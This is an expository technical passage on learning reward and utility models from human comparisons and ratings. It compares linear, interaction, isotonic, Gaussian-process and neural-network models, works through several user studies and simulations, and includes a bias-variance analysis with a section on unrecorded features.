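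The penalty relies on the assumption that a reward which ranks a pair correctly also gives it the right values. This is false for the coin collector in the maze, whose linear utility ranks every pair of finished runs correctly but overvalues large hauls. The penalty would therefore hinder the needed correction. The method gradually weakens the penalty during training in case the assumption is false. But comparisons of finished runs would still give no evidence against the old reward's ranking, so the program also needs comparisons between gambles. And if $g$ depends only on the old features, it can't represent a missing one.

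## Richer utility models and what they cost

A developer who enlarges the utility model must choose which functions to allow. More flexible functions remove more errors but usually require more answers. People often judge nonlinearly. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a qualitative study of kidney-allocation judgments in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear transformations.

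### Products of features

The smallest change adds a weight for each pair of features:

$$U(\phi)=\sum_i w_i\phi_i+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,\phi_i\phi_j.$$

Logistic regression can fit this as before, with the products as extra features. The coffee robot would have 10 weights instead of 4.

Adding the product $x_1x_2$ to the linear model is enough to represent the chatbot user who values the smaller of accuracy and clarity, as long as she sees only the original four answers. The product is 0.2025 for the balanced answer and zero for the rest, so a weight of 2.22 on the product and zero on the individual features gives every answer its true utility. But if the chatbot can also give an answer with features (0.9, 0.3), the model assigns it a utility of 0.6 and ranks it above the balanced answer, which has a utility of 0.45. The user values the new answer at only 0.3.

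A designer can go further, with products of three or more features, a curve for each feature and a final curve over the total:

$$U(\phi)=F\Big(\sum_{I}\gamma_I\prod_{i\in I}h_i(\phi_i)\Big),$$

where $I$ runs over all sets of features, and $F$ and the $h_i$ never decrease. Kitch and Shah prove that even this family is too small. They study evaluators who score an item on several criteria and then give it an overall score, like peer reviewers, and they assume only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. For two or more criteria with at least four levels each, they construct a preference function that no member of the family can match. If all combinations of scores are equally common, the mean squared error stays above a fixed constant however many data there are. The family includes weighted sums, so the theorem also applies to linear regression.

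Kitch and Shah describe this error as equivalent to random guessing up to a constant factor. But the constant in their proof is about 0.00005, where the worst possible error is 1, so the theorem shows that the bias persists without showing that it is large. Linear regression's error can be much larger than this constant. If two criteria run from 1 to 5 and the overall score is the smaller one divided by five, the best weighted sum has a mean squared error of 0.0144, more than 250 times the constant.

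They also show that the mix of items can distort the weights, as the mix of questions did for the coffee robot. Suppose an evaluator approves an item only if it meets two criteria. If items that meet only the first are three times as common as items that meet only the second, a least-squares fit without an intercept gives the second criterion three times the weight of the first.

### Functions that only have to increase

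A developer can also allow every function that never decreases in any feature, instead of adding terms. These functions, called isotonic, can have any thresholds or interactions that respect this rule. To fit one to ratings, a program assigns a value to each combination of criterion scores, minimizing the squared error under this rule. For example, if papers with scores (2, 3) have an average overall rating of 0.6 and equally many papers with scores (3, 3) have an average of 0.5, the fit gives both 0.55.

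With few ratings, this approach fits too much of the noise. Kitch and Shah therefore pull the isotonic function $f$ towards a linear function $g$, and fit the two together:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal X_n|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_n}\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $x_j$ are the criterion scores of item $j$, $y_j$ is its overall score and $\mathcal X_n$ is the set of distinct combinations in the data. At $\lambda=0$ the fit is purely isotonic, and at $\lambda=\infty$ it is linear. The program tries 20 values of $\lambda$ on three quarters of the data, keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter, and refits on all the data. Unless the chosen fit is linear, a combination that isn't in the data gets the midpoint of the range that the order allows.

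If the true function is linear, the method's worst-case error is at most that of linear regression times a factor that grows slowly with the number of $\lambda$ values. If the true function is isotonic, the error tends to zero at a rate of about $N^{-1/d}$ with $N$ ratings and $d$ criteria, provided every combination of criteria values has some chance of appearing. The rate slows as the number of criteria grows. With six criteria, halving the bound takes about 64 times as many ratings, compared with twice as many for a correct linear model.

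They tested the method on three utility functions from economics, with two criteria scored from 1 to 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Up to a scale factor, the functions were:

- **Linear:** $a_1x_1+a_2x_2$, where a gain on one criterion can always make up for a loss on the other.
- **Leontief:** $\min(a_1x_1,\,a_2x_2)$, where only the weaker criterion counts.
- **Cobb–Douglas:** $x_1^{a_1}x_2^{a_2}$, where a gain on one criterion is worth more when the other is high.

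Each test had 50 trials with between 50 and 1,000 ratings. On the linear utility, the new method and linear regression did about equally well. On the Cobb–Douglas and Leontief utilities, linear regression stopped improving at around 400 ratings, while the new method kept improving. For the Leontief utility, linear regression's error was 1.2 times the new method's at 50 ratings and more than 13 times at 1,000. A neural network constrained to be monotone did about as well as the new method on the linear and Cobb–Douglas utilities but much worse on the Leontief one.

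The benefit on real data depended on whether the error included noise. In 332,349 hotel reviews from 2019, travellers rated six aspects of their stay and gave an overall rating. The new method predicted the overall rating only slightly better than linear regression, with an error of 0.217 compared with 0.245. Most of that error is noise, which Kitch and Shah estimated by fitting the best isotonic function directly to the test reviews. Their method reduced the error above the noise level by 69%, from 0.041 for linear regression to 0.013. In smaller data sets of peer reviews and engineering evaluations, the improvements were not statistically significant.

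The criteria in peer reviews also clearly interacted. In 75,859 reviews for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, one more point on a criterion raised the fitted overall rating by about 0.4 when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. Kitch and Shah had to calculate this from the fitted values because an isotonic function has no weights that would show it.

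All these results come from scores, not pairwise choices. To apply the idea to comparisons, a program could give each combination its own utility, keep the order constraints, and maximize the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which is concave in those utilities. But the guarantees and simulations don't cover that version, and the order constraints would help less because they don't directly rank two options that trade one feature against another, and most useful questions involve such trade-offs. The designer must also know in which direction each feature is better, so the constraints can't be applied to the refrigerator's temperature.

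### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process can represent a utility that rises and then falls. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian. A kernel specifies how strongly two options' utilities are correlated. Bıyık and colleagues use a kernel based on

$$k(\Psi,\Psi')=e^{-\theta\|\Psi-\Psi'\|^2},$$

where $\Psi$ and $\Psi'$ are the features of two trajectories, so that similar trajectories tend to have similar utilities. They subtract a term that fixes the utility at zero for one reference point, because comparisons cannot determine the constant.

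Leaving that term aside, with $\theta=0.1$ the utilities of two refrigerator settings one degree apart have a correlation of 0.90, and those of settings five degrees apart have a correlation of 0.08. Comparisons of settings below 5 °C would have little effect on the estimate for 10 °C, which stays uncertain, whereas the linear model would put high probability on 10 °C being best. Active selection also works better here, because the model treats the shape of the curve as unknown, so questions can be chosen to reveal it.

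To fit the Gaussian process, Bıyık and colleagues assume a probit response model and apply Bayes' rule. The exact posterior is not a Gaussian process, so they find the most probable utilities for the options shown so far and approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on them. They then choose the next pair by mutual information, as with the linear model.

They tested the method in simulations and with people who taught a robot arm to play mini-golf with eight targets of different value. Two features, the speed and angle of the shot, determine where the ball goes, but the utility can have a peak at each target, which no weighted sum of speed and angle can represent. A linear model could use the distance to every target instead, but someone would have to know the targets in advance. They report that the method needed less data than the baselines they compared it with. Bıyık, Huynh and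 colleagues (2023) later published a journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*.

The method still relies on hand-designed features, and the researchers assume there are only a few so that the computation stays manageable. More features also require more answers, because each answer gives information mainly about similar options. If each of the four coffee features had five clearly different levels, there would be 625 combinations, but ten questions show at most 20 motions. If the kernel parameter $\theta$ is too small, the modeled utility is smoother than the true one, and its predictions far from the data can be confidently wrong, like those of a linear model.

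### A learned feature beside the hand-coded ones

Katz and colleagues keep the weighted sum and let a neural network supply an extra feature:

$$r(s)=w_{\text{hand}}^\top\phi_{\text{hand}}(s)+w_{\text{net}}\,\phi_{\text{net}}(s).$$

They applied this to simulated driving, with four hand-coded features for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and took as input the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from another car. Training adjusted the network and the weights together to predict which trajectory the user would choose, using the usual logistic response model.

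Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions that the program selected using only the hand-coded features, and then 75 standard test questions. For each driver, the researchers trained 40 networks on 70 of the first 100 answers and kept the five that best predicted the other 30. The learned feature improved accuracy on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. Adding more than one learned feature did not significantly improve the results.

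The learned feature also changed the policies. With only the hand-coded features, the best trajectories were almost the same for all but one driver. With the learned feature, they varied more, and all of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions except those of the driver for whom accuracy had not improved. The researchers did not ask the drivers whether they preferred these trajectories, so the study measures prediction accuracy but not regret.

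This approach can correct a wrong functional form and can recover a missing feature if the network can compute it from its inputs. The weights on the hand-coded features remain but are harder to interpret. For one driver, the learned feature included its own versions of heading and collision avoidance, so the weights on the hand-coded versions no longer describe everything the model has learned about either behavior.

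### Networks without predefined features

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces the whole weighted sum with a neural network that scores each recorded state of the robot and the objects around it. A trajectory's utility is the sum of these scores, averaged over three separately trained networks.

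A network would learn little from a handful of choices alone, so Mehta and Losey also use demonstrations and physical corrections. Their program makes many slightly distorted copies of each demonstrated motion and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the networks to score the original above the copies. It treats corrections similarly and uses ordinary comparisons unchanged. One demonstration yields many artificial comparisons, but they are only as good as the demonstration. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table and so always stops the robot short of the goal.

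In one simulation, 500 artificial users each gave one demonstration and answered ten preference questions. Their utilities were weighted sums of three features: the robot's distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height above the table. The researchers compared the networks with DemPref, a Bayesian method that learns a weighted sum. When DemPref had all three features, it had significantly lower regret than the networks. When one was missing, the networks did better. DemPref then got worse as the users answered more questions, because it treated every answer as evidence about the two features it had.

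A second set of simulations taught three tasks through demonstrations and corrections, and compared the networks with two feature-based methods. When all features were known, the networks matched both methods on one task, matched one and did worse than the other on the second, and did worse than both on the third. When one feature was missing, they did better than both methods on two tasks. On the remaining task they did better than one method, but their advantage over the other was not significant ($p=0.074$). When no features were known, they did better on all three tasks.

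Mehta and Losey also had 15 people each teach a real robot arm one of three tasks, using six inputs per method. The networks had significantly lower regret than two of the three alternatives on every task, and lower regret than all three on one task. None of the alternatives used predefined features, so the study doesn't show how the networks compare with a linear model for real users.

Flexible networks can also rely on features that should not matter, as in the spinning robot example. They can have large errors on unusual outcomes, and a policy search may exploit those errors.

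### When few answers favour the weighted sum

Imagine repeating the whole study many times with new data. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the fitted utility of an option, $\bar f(x)$ its average over the repetitions and $f(x)$ the true utility. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-f(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

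More data reduces the variance of a model that is too simple, but not its bias. More flexible models usually have less bias and more variance, because they estimate more parameters from the same data.

We can calculate the squared bias and the variance for a case like Kitch and Shah's Leontief simulation. Two criteria run from 1 to 5, the true score is the smaller one divided by five, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. If $N$ ratings are spread evenly over the 25 combinations, a least-squares fit with $p$ parameters has an average variance of $0.04p/N$. Here $p$ is 3 for a weighted sum with an intercept, 4 if we add the product of the two criteria, and 25 if each combination has its own value. The squared biases for these three models are 0.0144, 0.0036 and 0.

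| Ratings | Weighted sum | Weighted sum and product | One value per combination |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0.0192 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| 50 | 0.0168 | 0.0068 | 0.0200 |
| 100 | 0.0156 | 0.0052 | 0.0100 |
| 400 | 0.0147 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0145 | 0.0037 | 0.0010 |

The weighted sum has less error than the 25 separate values until there are about 60 ratings. By 400 ratings, variance makes up only 2% of the weighted sum's error, so further ratings hardly help, consistent with the plateau in the simulations. Adding a single product to the weighted sum removes three quarters of the bias and adds almost no variance, and the separate values overtake that model only after about 230 ratings. If the true utility were linear, the weighted sum would have about an eighth of the error of the separate values at every sample size.

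Comparisons carry less information than these ratings. When the options are close in utility and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a fit with $p$ weights has an average squared error of about $4p/N$ in the index, in addition to its squared bias. Adding the six products to the coffee robot's four features therefore reduces the total error only if it lowers the squared bias by more than $24/N$. With 100 answers, this means that leaving the products out must distort the index by more than about 0.5 on a typical question, enough to change a choice probability from 50% to 62%. With ten answers, the threshold is about 1.5, which would change the probability from 50% to 82%. The formula is rough for so few answers, but it suggests that the robot should try to learn interactions from ten answers only if they strongly affect the person's preferences.

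For networks, the number of parameters is a poor guide to variance. Katz and colleagues' network had about 600 parameters and only 70 answers to learn from, yet it improved the predictions, probably because the hand-coded features supplied most of the useful information and the researchers kept only networks that did well on held-out answers. A prior or a penalty can also reduce the variance of any flexible model, but it adds some bias. Kitch and Shah's choice of $\lambda$ makes this trade-off automatically, and in about half of their simulations the selected value was between the purely isotonic and purely linear extremes.

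The table measures errors in utility, not regret. The weighted sum's bias causes no regret if the program can choose (5, 5), but it can cause regret when the options require trade-offs, as with the chatbot's limited effort.

### Inputs that nobody recorded

Now let $x$ be everything the system records about an option, and let the true utility $U$ also depend on something else. For any function $g$ of the recorded inputs,

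$$\mathbb{E}\big[(U-g(x))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[U\mid x]-g(x))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(U\mid x)\big].$$

A flexible model with enough ratings can bring the first term close to zero. The second term doesn't contain $g$, so no choice of $g$ can reduce it.

Suppose half of the coffee cups have lids, but the robot doesn't record which. Moving fast is worth 1 more than moving slowly when the cup has a lid and 3 less when it doesn't. The average difference is −1, so a robot using a utility model learned from ratings always moves slowly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to comparisons would put the difference at about −0.45, which leads to the same choice. A robot that recorded the lid could move fast only when the cup has one, and gain 0.5 on average over always moving slowly.

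A more flexible utility model can make up for a missing feature only when that feature is a function of the recorded inputs. In Mehta and Losey's experiments, the missing features were quantities such as the robot's distance from a laptop, which the network could compute from the recorded positions. Its success therefore doesn't show that it would work when the utility depends on an unrecorded input.

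Katz and colleagues found a limit of this kind in their driving study. Their network received the distance between the two cars but not which car was in front, so it had to give the same value to being ahead of the other car and being behind it. After they added an input based on the cars' relative position and speed, the learned feature for one driver favoured being in front. The simulator already had the necessary data, so the researchers only had to pass them to the network.

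The hotel review data are incomplete. The new method had a prediction error of 0.217, and even the isotonic function fitted directly to the test reviews had an error of about 0.204. Some of that error comes from travellers with different tastes or inconsistent ratings, and some may come from events that none of the six ratings covers, such as a dispute over the bill. Kitch and Shah suggest also using the text of the reviews, which would help with the disputes that travellers wrote about.
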